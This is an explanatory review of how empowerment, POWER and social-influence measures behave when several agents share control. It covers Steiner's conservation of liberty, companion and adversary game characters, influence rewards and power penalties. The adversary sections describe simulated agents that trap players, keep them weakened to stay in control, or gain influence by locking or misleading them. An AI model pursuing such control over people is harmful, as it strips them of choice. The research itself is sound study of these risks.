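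A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose the human has four possible moves, including staying put, and only the next reward matters. The human's best average reward is about 0.67 if the AI has three possible moves and about 0.65 if it has four. The AI, by contrast, has learned exactly what the human will do, so it can pick the best of its own rewards. That is worth 0.75 on average with three moves and 0.80 with four, wherever the human stands. Consistent with this, Harris and Suo found that the AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position when the two could share a cell.

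On these figures, moving from the corridor to the junction raises the AI's POWER by 0.05 and lowers the human's by about 0.02. POWER is rivalrous here but not constant-sum, and a negative correlation across positions is not evidence that the total is fixed. Much of the rivalry comes from how Harris and Suo modelled the two agents. A real person would notice the AI's habits and adjust, whereas the simulated human keeps a plan made for an AI that moves at random. When the researchers instead had the AI follow a fixed routine during the human's training, the human tended to become easier to exploit. They also note that real rewards are sparser than theirs, which varied evenly over every position.

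In a smaller experiment on a 3-by-3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their rewards were unrelated and 1 when their rewards were identical. It reached zero only when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2, so the agents' goals had to overlap somewhat before their POWER stopped conflicting. The exact threshold depends on how the researchers mixed shared and unrelated rewards.

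### Steiner's conservation of liberty

Steiner's claim is about pure negative freedom. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, defines a person as unfree to do something if and only if someone else has made it impossible. A neighbour's wall makes people unfree to enter the garden if it is too high for them to climb. They are still free to enter if they can climb the wall with huge effort, or if there is an open door but a credible threat to kill anyone who goes through it. According to Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer all make a person's degree of freedom depend on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents. Like empowerment, this measure depends on what a person can do, regardless of what they want, but it also counts different movements that lead to the same result,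 which empowerment does not.

Every action requires physical things, such as a place to stand and objects to handle, at a particular time. A blog post, *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), summarizes Steiner's premise that people are free to act if they have the things the action requires, or would have them if they tried, and that if they lack those things, someone else has them. Two people cannot both have the same thing at the same time, so Steiner concludes that a fully specified freedom can belong to only one person at a time. For example, Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but they could not both have been free to win it.

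Steiner derives a "Law of Conservation of Liberty" from this in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), under which there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty". When one person loses a freedom, another gains it. In an earlier paper, *How Free* (1983), Steiner found a hint of the same idea in Karl Marx, who wrote that freedom of the press exists even under censorship, but the government has it.

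Inventions add freedoms, such as fetching a beer from a refrigerator, that nobody in ancient Athens had. Steiner argues that this is consistent with the law because inventions also create unfreedoms. When someone puts a beer in a refrigerator, they become free to fetch it and their neighbour becomes unfree to fetch that same beer. David Schmidtz (1996), in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights*, asked Steiner whether the total number of options could ever change on balance. Steiner replied that the options people lack always grow to match, so the net change is zero.

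The four switches fit this law. If Ana has three and Ben has one, she has three quarters of the available freedoms and he has a quarter. However the four switches are divided, the shares add up to one and the bits to four. But if an electrician gives Ana a fifth switch and lamp, the shares become four fifths and one fifth, and total empowerment rises to five bits. Ben can still do everything he could do before, and he has lost only in the sense that there is one more switch he cannot use. Steiner's total is still one because it adds up shares of the whole, whatever the size of the whole.

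With the number of rooms fixed at eight, the two people's shares add up to one whether Ana has one room or four, but their total empowerment is higher with the even split. Steiner's law conserves the number of rooms in this example, but it does not follow that the range of outcomes the two people can choose between is also conserved.

Schmidtz points out that if the law were true, nobody could justify taking freedom from some people on the ground that doing so increases the total. The only question left would be how to distribute freedom.

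### Can two people have the same freedom?

Schmidtz doubts the premise that each freedom belongs to one person at a time. Becker and McEnroe could not both win their tennis match, but each was free to concede it, because neither intended to concede and so neither prevented the other from doing so. Similarly, if nobody is going to take a particular seat on a bus, every passenger is free to take it. Steiner rules out such shared freedoms by asking what would happen if everyone tried to exercise them at once.

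This disagreement closely parallels the case of the chess beginners, who can both have the POWER to win. POWER and empowerment each measure what one person could do while other people's behaviour is held fixed, so several people can have the same unused opportunity, and the sum across people counts it several times. In Steiner's test, we suppose that everyone uses the opportunity, which removes the double counting. In Stavrianos and Turner's theorem, the double counting disappears only at equilibrium.

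The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a case of extreme double counting. Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door will let out only one person and then lock for good. None of them is going to try, so each is free to leave, even though only one can. Each prisoner can choose between staying and leaving as long as the others stay put, so each has one bit of empowerment, and the individual figures add up to ten bits. Together they can bring about only eleven results, or 3.46 bits, because either nobody leaves or exactly one person does. With an ordinary door they could bring about 1,024 results, or ten bits, which would equal the sum of their individual empowerments.

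In *Freedom and its Distribution*, Andreas Schmidt (2013) accepts Kramer's reply to Cohen's case, which is that the prisoners do have less individual freedom than people behind an ordinary door, because none of them is free to leave without trapping the rest. Empowerment does not capture this difference, because staying and leaving are two outcomes in both rooms, even if each prisoner's sensor also registers whether the others can still get out.

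### Sharing a room instead of dividing it

Andreas Schmidt quotes a different objection to conservation, which Carter made in 1999. Carter imagines an empty room marked out into ten spaces, each as large as one body. A person alone in the room is free to occupy any of the ten. When a second person arrives, the conservation view implies that each has five tenths of the original freedom. Carter replies that this is right only if a wall divides the room in half and each person keeps to one side. If they share the whole room, each person takes up only one space at a time, leaving the other free to occupy any of the remaining nine, so their shares add up to eighteen tenths.

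The same is true of Ana and Ben's eight rooms. If they share the rooms instead of dividing them, agree never to be in the same one, and can see where the other is, each can choose among seven. That gives each of them 2.81 bits, compared with 2 bits if each has four private rooms. If Ben instead picks rooms at random and Ana cannot see which one he is in, she ends up in the corridor on one attempt in eight, but she still has 2.63 bits.

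Sharing the switches does not have this advantage. If Ana and Ben can both flip all four switches, each lamp works like the one on the staircase, so each person has full control only while the other leaves them alone. The rooms are different because each person's outcome is their own position, and one body takes up only one room. The four lamps are the outcome for both people, and a lamp cannot be on for one and off for the other.

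This difference holds quite generally for effective empowerment, which counts control as people actually use it. If Ana's actions A and Ben's actions B are independent and both affect the same outcome S, then

$$I(A;S) + I(B;S) \;\le\; I(A,B;S) \;\le\; H(S)$$

Their effective empowerments cannot add up to more than the entropy of the outcome, which is at most four bits for four lamps. The total can easily be lower, because interference accounts for some of that entropy. Empowerment is not subject to this limit. In matching pennies, two players who always show heads have a combined two bits of empowerment over a result that can carry only one bit, but neither has any effective empowerment.

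Andreas Schmidt also rejects conservation for another reason. If one person breaks another's legs, the victim can no longer walk around, and it is hard to see who has gained what the victim lost. Better sanitation, conversely, makes people healthier and so able to do more. This argument assumes that freedom means ability, which Steiner does not accept. But empowerment measures ability, so the argument applies to it. If Ana and Ben each have four private rooms and Ben can no longer leave the one he is in, he loses two bits of empowerment and Ana gains none, even though the physical space has not changed.

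### When the total stays fixed

| Arrangement | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four switches, two each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four switches, three for Ana | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A fifth switch, three for Ana | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Two switches each, one of Ben's broken | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Eight rooms, four each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Eight rooms, seven for Ana | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Eight rooms, shared | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.61 |
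| Four rooms each, Ben unable to walk | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the first two rows illustrate constant-sum control. In those rows, nobody adds or destroys a switch, each switch has exactly one user, and a switch is worth one bit to whoever has it. If any of these conditions fails, the total can change. New equipment raises it, while injury, breakage and interference lower it, often without benefiting anyone. Where an extra option is worth less to someone who already has many, as with the rooms, even a transfer changes the total.

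For total POWER to be fixed, the players' rewards must be exactly opposed, and each player must have no way to gain by changing strategy. Colleagues who share a calendar or a thermostat rarely meet either condition, so a bystander's loss of control is not evidence that someone else has gained as much.

The answer also depends on what control means. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that everyone's power can increase at once if power means the capacity to carry out one's intentions, and that the zero-sum view comes from treating power merely as control over other people. Empowerment can mean either, depending on the sensor. If Ana's sensor registers her own position, Ben can gain control over his own position without taking any control from her. If it registers which room Ben is in, then to the extent that she decides his position, he does not.

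## What do agents do when they are built to raise or lower another's empowerment?

When one of Shah and colleagues' pendulum agents helped the other, it maximized the other's empowerment and ignored its own. A helper with its own body to protect has to trade the two off. Video-game researchers proposed a rule for this, because they wanted characters that behave sensibly in levels nobody has planned for. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used the rule to control a companion, a computer-controlled character that accompanies the player. (NPC stands for non-player character.)

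At each turn, the companion picks the action a that leads to the highest weighted total of three empowerments:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\Big(\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{C}] + \alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{P}] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{T}]\Big)$$

The first two terms are the companion's own empowerment and the player's. The third is transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor reading. The 𝔼 is an average over the player's possible next moves, all treated as equally likely. A 2018 version turns the companion into an adversary by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative.

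| Term | Whose actions | Whose later sensor reading | Weight for the companion | Weight for the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own empowerment | The character's | The character's | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Player's empowerment | The player's | The player's | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Transfer empowerment | The character's | The player's | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The planning horizon is two turns for the companion and three for the adversary.

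Transfer empowerment keeps the character where it can affect the player. A character can have a lot of influence from far away, for example by operating doors from a control room. Any influence on what the player senses counts, including the ability to shoot the player or open a door, so the term's weight is positive in both versions.

### The companion

The test game was a simple dungeon crawler, in which a player moves through rooms and corridors and fights enemies. Each character could move, shoot or do nothing. The companion could sense its own position, direction and health, and which characters were within two cells of it, but not the player's health.

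In the first scenario, an enemy was about to shoot the player. The companion killed the enemy whenever the player's weight was above zero, whatever the other two weights were. With that weight at zero, the companion had no reason to protect the player, because its own sensor did not register the player's health.

Even with a positive weight, the companion protected the player only if it looked ahead more turns than the player had health points. In many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies, so a wound does not reduce its empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made injured characters' actions fail some of the time, so that at half health, half of a character's attempted actions have no effect. If a player can either stay put or step to the right, this lowers their empowerment from one bit to 0.32 bits, because an onlooker who sees the player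 stay put can't tell whether they tried to move. With this change, the companion protected the player from wounds as well as from death.

In the second scenario, a narrow corridor joined two rooms. The companion had little empowerment in the corridor, where it could move only forwards or backwards. If it had maximized only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of its room while the player walked away. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player.

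When the companion stood directly beside the player, each blocked some of the other's moves, so both had less empowerment. The companion's own empowerment term and the player's term therefore both pushed the two apart. With the transfer empowerment term included, the companion stayed close but stood diagonal to the player, where it was less in the way.

The companion also tended to avoid the player's line of fire, because the calculation assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to take any other action. The researchers corrected this by adding a "trust" rule, which excludes from the calculation any player actions likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. Part of the companion's helpfulness therefore came from an assumption about the player that the researchers added by hand.

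In the last scenario, enemies threatened both characters. If the player could survive a hit, the companion first saved itself and let the player take the damage, then killed the player's attacker and dealt with its own. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. So whether the companion put its own control first depended on how much the player would lose.

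Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that the companion takes the player's goals into account through the player's empowerment. The player's sensor registered whether the game was running, lost or won, but the companion's rule does not model what the player is trying to do. The rule raises the player's ability to act, which helps when the player's goal requires more options.

### The adversary

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) tested the adversary in three levels of a similar game. They changed the characters' abilities between scenarios but kept the same rule, adjusting only its weights in some scenarios.

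A wall with a gap at each end divided the first level in two, with the adversary in one half and the player in the other. When the adversary could shoot, it stayed in its own half, where it had more room to move, and killed the player with two shots if they came in. The researchers call this character an opportunist. When they made the weight on the player's empowerment more negative and reduced the weight on the adversary's own, the adversary chased the player instead, and they call this character a daredevil. When the player could shoot too, the adversary dodged and kept its distance.

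The second level was a platform surrounded by lava, and characters lost one health point per turn in the lava. An adversary that could only move walked up to the player and blocked their way, which the companion had avoided doing by standing diagonally. When the adversary could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and then blocked every route back to the platform.

The researchers next gave the adversary the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it healed them just enough to keep them alive, leaving them too weak to get back to the platform. When the researchers lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

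The weights explain how this can happen. If all three terms that depend on a living player are counted as zero after the player's death, keeping the player alive raises the adversary's score when

$$0.5\,\Delta\mathfrak{E}^{A} + 0.1\,\mathfrak{E}^{T} > 0.5\,\mathfrak{E}^{P}$$

where Δ𝔈ᴬ is the empowerment that the adversary itself gains from having a living player to act on. Its sensor registers where a nearby player is, so being able to move the player around probably gives it more outcomes to choose between. A badly injured player has little empowerment, so the right-hand side is small. The player survives, but only in a condition that leaves the adversary in control.

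The adversary's tactics changed with the characters' abilities. When it could fly and shoot while the player could attack only at close range, it escaped over the lava and came back to shoot once the player had turned away. When both could push and strike, and the researchers added a tile that restored health, the two competed for the tile. An adversary close to death would take it, pushing the player off if necessary. The tile can hold only one character, so two characters that each cared only about their own empowerment might also have fought over it. This scenario used the standard weights, so it doesn't separate the effect of the adversary's hostility from that of the shortage of tiles.

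In the third level, the player walked down a corridor covered by three arrow turrets, while the adversary stood in another area beside the tiles that fired them. The adversary fired the right turrets as the player passed and waited between the tiles when the player was between turrets. As the player approached the opening between the two areas, the adversary left the tiles and attacked directly. If it started with half its health, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance. The adversary chose which turret to fire based on the player's empowerment and the transfer term. Its own empowerment could not guide that choice because the turrets did not affect its own sensor.

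Nobody programmed the adversary to block, push, imprison or ambush, so the results show that the rule can produce these behaviours. They don't show how reliably it does so. The study was small and qualitative, and the researchers controlled the player themselves and did not measure how often each behaviour occurred. The researchers also chose the combinations of levels and abilities that produced the biggest differences in behaviour, so their examples probably make the adversary look more inventive than a random selection would.

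### The effect of the sign and the weights

The effect of the weights is clearest in the examples of the four switches and the eight rooms. Suppose a character decides how to divide them with Ben, each must have at least one room, and transfer empowerment doesn't count.

| Weight on own empowerment | Weight on Ben's | Switches the character keeps | Rooms the character keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
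| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

The character may not help Ben even if it puts a positive weight on his empowerment. With the switches, where control is constant-sum, whoever has the larger weight gets all of it, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. With the rooms, the character can compromise, because an extra room is worth more to someone who has few.

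A selfish character and a hostile one divide both resources in the same way, so an onlooker could not tell them apart. When harming Ben brings the character no benefit, only the hostile one has a reason to break one of his switches. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the hostile one would even give up one of its own switches to break two of Ben's.

### Support and obstruction in creative work

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had already proposed using both signs in a slightly earlier paper, *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, which applied the rule to machines that make art or music with people or with one another. Their version can include any number of agents, each with its own weight and a plus or minus sign. They distinguish "positive" antagonism, which limits someone for a while so that they learn to work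 within the limit, from "negative" antagonism, which keeps the limit in place. A painting teacher who bans a student's favourite brush for one lesson is using positive antagonism.

The researchers worked out what the rule might do in three existing systems, without building anything for the paper. One was Drawing Apprentice, a program that takes turns with a person adding lines to a drawing. If it were set to lower the person's empowerment, it might offer them only thick brushes or cold colours. It might also show the canvas in grey while keeping the colours in its memory. The person's empowerment would then fall even though they could still choose any colour, because many of the choices would look the same.

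Another system, Curious Whispers, is a group of small robots that play tunes to each other. A hostile robot could play noise over a performance so the others couldn't make out the notes. The others might respond by moving to pitches the noise didn't reach, which would make the group's music more varied. A supportive robot could move an object to block the noise. The third system is Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba alongside a pianist. It could support the pianist by choosing tunes that leave many possible replies, and could raise its own empowerment by holding its mallets where they can reach the most notes.

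Guckelsberger and colleagues recognize that a machine may be unable to tell when to lift a helpful restriction, and suggest minimizing the person's empowerment as a shortcut. But minimization gives the machine no reason to lift the restriction. Someone outside the formula must decide when to switch from minimizing empowerment to maximizing it, or a machine meant to act as a demanding teacher will act as a saboteur.

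### What later work has kept

These studies help explain the formula, but they are dated as work on AI systems and reveal little about how a current AI model would behave. The characters did not learn. The program used a complete model of the game to work out every possible sequence of moves a few turns ahead, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of turns. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the EU research project INTERCOGAM, describes methods that need less computation for games without chance, but still calls the project's implementations proof of concept.

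The direction of the transfer term matters most for rivalry. Salge and Polani (2017) reversed it in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, so that it measures how much the human's actions influence what the robot senses. Their robot maximizes this influence along with its own empowerment and the human's. In one simulation, a robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close. Near that distance, the person gains influence over the robot's position and the robot loses control of it. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable is "a limited resource", and prefer the human-to-robot direction because it gives the robot no incentive to take control from the person.

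Salge and Polani's second reason is that they think people should not have to adapt to a robot by responding to it more reliably. Doing so would increase the robot's influence over them, just as a robot can increase a person's influence over it by responding more reliably to that person.

Even with the transfer term reversed, the three terms still have to be weighted. If the human's empowerment always came first, the other two terms would almost never matter, because some action nearly always raises the human's empowerment slightly. Salge and Polani point out that a robot would then have to let every other robot be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. They conjecture that the other two terms would become unnecessary if the robot looked far enough ahead, since a robot built to give a person many options next year does better if it stays in working order and responds to that person. Nobody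 has tested this over such a long horizon, and their own simulations look only a few steps ahead. They also warn that a short horizon suits obstacles and immediate dangers better than cases in which a restriction now, such as an environmental law, protects people's options later.

More recent research often omits the three-part rule. Shah and colleagues use no transfer term, and the assistants that Yang and colleagues study serve only their user. Transfer empowerment is still used as a training reward for cooperating agents. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) measured the capacity of the channel from one agent's action to another agent's next action, so an agent scores well only if it responds to its partner.

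Van der Heiden and colleagues tested this reward on a speaker that knew the target and a listener that had to move there. In the hardest task, where the listener could not see the landmarks and had to avoid obstacles, the reward cut the collision rate from 0.60 to 0.27 and brought the listener slightly closer to the target. In the easiest task, the listener ended up almost twice as far from the target as it did without the reward. After training with the reward on the hardest task, the speaker had nearly perfect control over the listener's movements. The listener lost nothing by giving up control, because the two agents shared a single score. The researchers left competitive tasks to future work.

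## Does rewarding influence over others take control away from them?

Researchers who train groups of agents often reward them for influencing one another, because agents that respond to each other coordinate better. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known reward of this kind, the social-influence reward. An agent receives it for changing what other agents do. People who share an office do not share a score, unlike the speaker and listener that van der Heiden and colleagues trained. Ana can change what Ben does by telling him something useful, which leaves his options as they were, or by taking options away.

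### How the reward works

Suppose Ana earns the reward for influencing Ben. Its size depends on how differently Ben would have acted if Ana had done something else in the same situation. The training program computes this in four steps:

1. Ana acts, and the program works out how likely Ben is to take each of his possible actions in response. These probabilities are his conditional distribution.
2. The program replaces Ana's action with others she could have taken and works out Ben's response to each.
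3. It averages these responses, giving more weight to the actions Ana was more likely to choose. The average is Ben's marginal distribution, which describes how he would act if he took no account of her.
4. Ana's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.

If there are several other agents, the program adds up the divergences:

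$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\Big]$$

Here aᵏ is Ana's action, ãᵏ is an action she could have taken, aʲ is another agent's action and sʲ is that agent's situation.

Suppose Ana can see an orchard that Ben can't. Ben heads for it 90% of the time when she walks towards it and 10% of the time when she stands still. If she does each half the time, his marginal probability of going is 50%, and either action earns her 0.53 bits. If she walks towards the orchard only 10% of the time, each walk earns 1.79 bits, but standing still earns almost nothing and her average falls to 0.21 bits.

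That average equals the mutual information between Ana's actions and Ben's. Jaques and colleagues prove this in general and describe the reward as a social form of empowerment. The reward corresponds to effective empowerment, so Ana gets no reward if she always does the same thing, however closely Ben watches her.

### Apples and a dirty river

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games. In each, five agents earned a point for every apple they collected and could see only part of the map. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more are left, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Agents could also fire a beam, which lost them one point and took 50 points from any agent it hit.

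In the first version of the reward, some agents earned a bonus for influencing other agents, which did not earn one. In the second, agents earned the bonus only for influencing others through messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' moves and used its predictions to compute its own bonus. The table gives each group's total score, as well as scores for agents without a bonus and for an earlier method that penalized agents whose scores differed too much from the group's.

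| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal scores | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence computed from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than no bonus, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The Harvest results also exclude runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer picker raises the total.

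A group's total score doesn't show how that score is divided among its members. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents directly on the total, they found no solution to Cleanup that both scored above 20 and left every agent with a positive score. They therefore also weighted each total by how equal the individual scores were, and the agents rewarded for influence still scored higher than those trained without that reward.

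In the Cleanup run described in most detail, the agent rewarded for influence influenced another agent by giving it information. The rewarded agent moved only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still. The other agent, which could not see the apples, came to treat this movement as a sign that there were some.

In the message version, each agent sent one symbol per step, which the others received a step later. The best results in Cleanup came from training the messages on influence alone, ignoring the sender's own score. An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded only occasionally.

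Agents that were influenced more also earned more reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation between being influenced and individual reward was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that influential messages help the listener. The evidence is fairly weak because the correlation compares separate training runs. In runs where training goes well, agents may both respond more to messages and collect more apples, even if the messages don't cause the higher reward.

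Jaques and colleagues also argue that influence through messages avoids the risk of uncooperative influence, because the listener can ignore them, and a listener trained only on its own score will respond only if the message helps it. They add that this may fail if two agents meet only once, since a liar then has no reputation to lose. Their argument also doesn't rule out threats. If a symbol means that Ana will fire her beam unless Ben leaves the orchard, obeying the message helps him.

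### Pointing to a room and locking one

Suppose Ben is in a corridor and has to enter one of two rooms. His meeting is equally likely to be in either, and Ana knows which. She can point to a room, and Ben will enter it. Or she can lock a room, and Ben will see the lock and enter the other.

| What Ana does | Ana's influence (bits) | Ben's empowerment (bits) | Ben finds the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
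| Points to the right room | 1 | 1 | Always |
| Points to the wrong room | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Locks the wrong room | 1 | 0 | Always |
| Locks the right room | 1 | 0 | Never |

Ana's influence is the same in every row, because Ben would otherwise be equally likely to enter either room and her action determines which one he enters. The influence reward therefore gives her no reason to point to a room rather than lock one. Ben's empowerment, measured after Ana acts, is one bit if he can still enter either room and zero if he can enter only one. It falls when she locks a room but not when she lies to him.

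In general, mutual information doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if someone rewires an interface so that every goal a person pursues produces the wrong outcome, the mutual information between the person's goal and the outcome stays the same. Until Ben learns that Ana always points to the wrong room, she has full influence and he misses his meetings. Once he learns this, he can use her lies to find the right room.

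Effective empowerment would not distinguish pointing from locking. Ben responds the same way whenever he sees Ana take the same action, so his effective empowerment is zero in all four rows. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind. They define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions. If two agents interact only with each other, one agent's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. In poker, for example, a player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, so the opponent has more to respond to.

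Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and its own empowerment over the same period has a fixed upper limit. If Ana and Ben exchange signals and he only ever repeats what she last sent, she has influence over him and he has none over her. The limit does not prevent Ben from taking the lead later. The result concerns an agent's actual behaviour, so it limits effective empowerment, and Ben can follow Ana's directions all day while still being able to walk into the other room.

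The influence reward gives Ana a reason not to confine Ben permanently. If she locks the same room every day, his behaviour no longer depends on anything she varies, and she earns nothing. She earns a full bit only if the lock is unpredictable. So the reward can encourage her to interfere with Ben, but it discourages restrictions that leave him no choices for her to influence.

This probably explains the result of a small experiment in which Jaques and colleagues shut one agent in a box and let another choose between opening it and eating apples. Agents trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, and agents trained without it never did. The reward peaked when the box opened, since the freed agent could then act very differently. But the agent outside had no way to shut anyone in a box, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reward would also lead it to do that. Jaques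 and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way.

### Rewarding agents for responding

Because the social-influence reward requires agents to vary their actions, it can disrupt a good strategy that calls for doing the same thing repeatedly. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, replaced it with the same version of transfer empowerment that they used in 2022:

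$$\mathfrak{E}^{k \to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega^k} I(A^k_t;\,A^j_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

Because the maximum is taken over every policy ω that Ana could follow, this quantity can be high even if she doesn't vary her behaviour, as long as Ben would respond if she did. The researchers added it to the agents' shared score.

The first test used a speaker and a listener. With six possible targets, five symbols and obstacles only the speaker could see, the listener reached the target in 61% of episodes with transfer empowerment, 41% without it and 32% with the social-influence reward. With three targets, three symbols and no obstacles, transfer empowerment made almost no difference. In the 2022 follow-up, the social-influence reward produced the fewest collisions on the hardest task, at 22%, but left the listener about twice as far from the target as the other methods.

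For larger groups, van der Heiden and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation. It treats the group as one agent and measures the channel capacity from the agents' combined actions to the next state of the world. With this measure as a bonus, three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 81% without it, and their collision rate fell from 53% to 13%. In a driving simulator with three cars, the bonus cut collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. The cars gave way earlier, which kept them out of positions where they could hardly manoeuvre.

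Neither measure would protect Ben from losing control to Ana. In the corridor, her transfer empowerment is one bit whether she points or locks. It remains one bit even if she locks the same room every day, as long as she could lock the other. Raising it means making Ben more responsive to her. The measure for the whole group is also one bit whether Ben or Ana decides which room he enters, just as four switches give a pair four bits however they divide them. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that transfer empowerment doesn't measure whether a response is good. They rely on the task's reward for that, which protects Ben only if it already includes what he wants.

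### Penalizing the power of others

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, treat influence as a danger to the team. If everyone relies on one member, a fault or an act of sabotage by that member can ruin everyone's work. They define one agent's power over another as the most it could reduce the other's expected reward by changing its action for a single step:

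$$\text{power}(i,j \mid s,\pi) = V_i(s,\pi) - \min_{a_j} V_i(s, a_j, \pi)$$

V is the total reward that agent i can expect from state s. In the first term, everyone follows the usual policies π, and in the second, agent j first takes the action that is worst for i. Unlike POWER, this quantity measures what someone else could take from an agent, and not what the agent could attain. Each agent then maximizes its task reward minus a penalty:

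$$U_i = U_i^{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_t \text{power}(i,j \mid s_t,\pi)$$

With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the other agents' power. In one of their examples, a player can choose X, which earns 3 but lets an opponent reduce this to 0, or Y, which earns 2 whatever the opponent does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ, so the player prefers Y when λ is above one third.

The penalty applies in every state, including states the agents reach only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, agents would go back to relying on a partner who had just failed them. Li and Dennis also prove that a stable set of policies always exists. They construct a second game in which an adversary takes over a partner for one step with probability λ, and show that its expected rewards match the penalized objective.

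They tested the penalty in a version of Overcooked where two cooks shared a nearby pot and each had a private pot farther away. One cook could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and one wrong ingredient ruined a soup. The highest-scoring plan made nine soups, with one cook using the shared pot and the other a private one. When both cooks used their private pots, they made eight soups, but neither could spoil the other's work. With λ = 0.25, adding the penalty at every step reduced the task reward from 105 to 94 and cut each cook's exposure to the other's power by about 60%.

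In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that lost the agents 100,000 points. The penalty again reduced the task reward to 94, and it cut the average power over each agent from well over 100,000 to about 135. Li and Dennis also tried an alternative in which a partner occasionally committed sabotage during training. This kept the full task reward but left the agents exposed to enormous losses, because the sabotage was too rare for them to learn from reliably.

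In the corridor, suppose that finding the meeting is worth 1 to Ben. If he trusts Ana's directions, he would lose all of that if she pointed to the wrong room, so her power over him is 1 and the penalized value of trusting her is 1 − λ. If he can check both rooms himself, and doing so lowers his payoff by 0.2, he will prefer to check when λ is above 0.2. If Ana can lock a room, her power is again 1, but checking does not help him. The penalty therefore encourages Ben to depend less on Ana only when he has an alternative.

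The definition also misses harm that is already happening. If Ana's usual policy is to lock the right room, she has no worse action to switch to, so her power over Ben is zero. Li and Dennis accept a similar implication in an example where one player loses about 10 points whatever the other does. They conclude that the other player has no power because the loss is inevitable. In Ben's case, the penalty would be zero, though his low task reward would still show that something was wrong.

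Of these objectives, the power penalty comes closest to protecting a person whose control is being taken. But in Li and Dennis's design, each agent is penalized for the power that others have over it, so Ana has no reason to reduce her power over Ben. To protect a bystander, a designer would have to penalize the assistant for its own power over the bystander. The penalty also requires knowing Ben's reward, which empowerment was meant to avoid. Li and Dennis tested it only on teams with a shared reward.

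### Influence rewards since 2025

More recent methods try to reward only useful influence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MAGIC* that an agent can strongly affect a teammate and still make the team do worse, for instance by forcing the teammate off a good route to its prey. Their method predicts a teammate's future several steps ahead, both for the action the agent took and for alternatives. It then multiplies the difference between these predictions by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team's prospects have improved. Average final performance was 26.9% higher than that of leading earlier methods in simple movement games and 10.1% higher in StarCraft battles.

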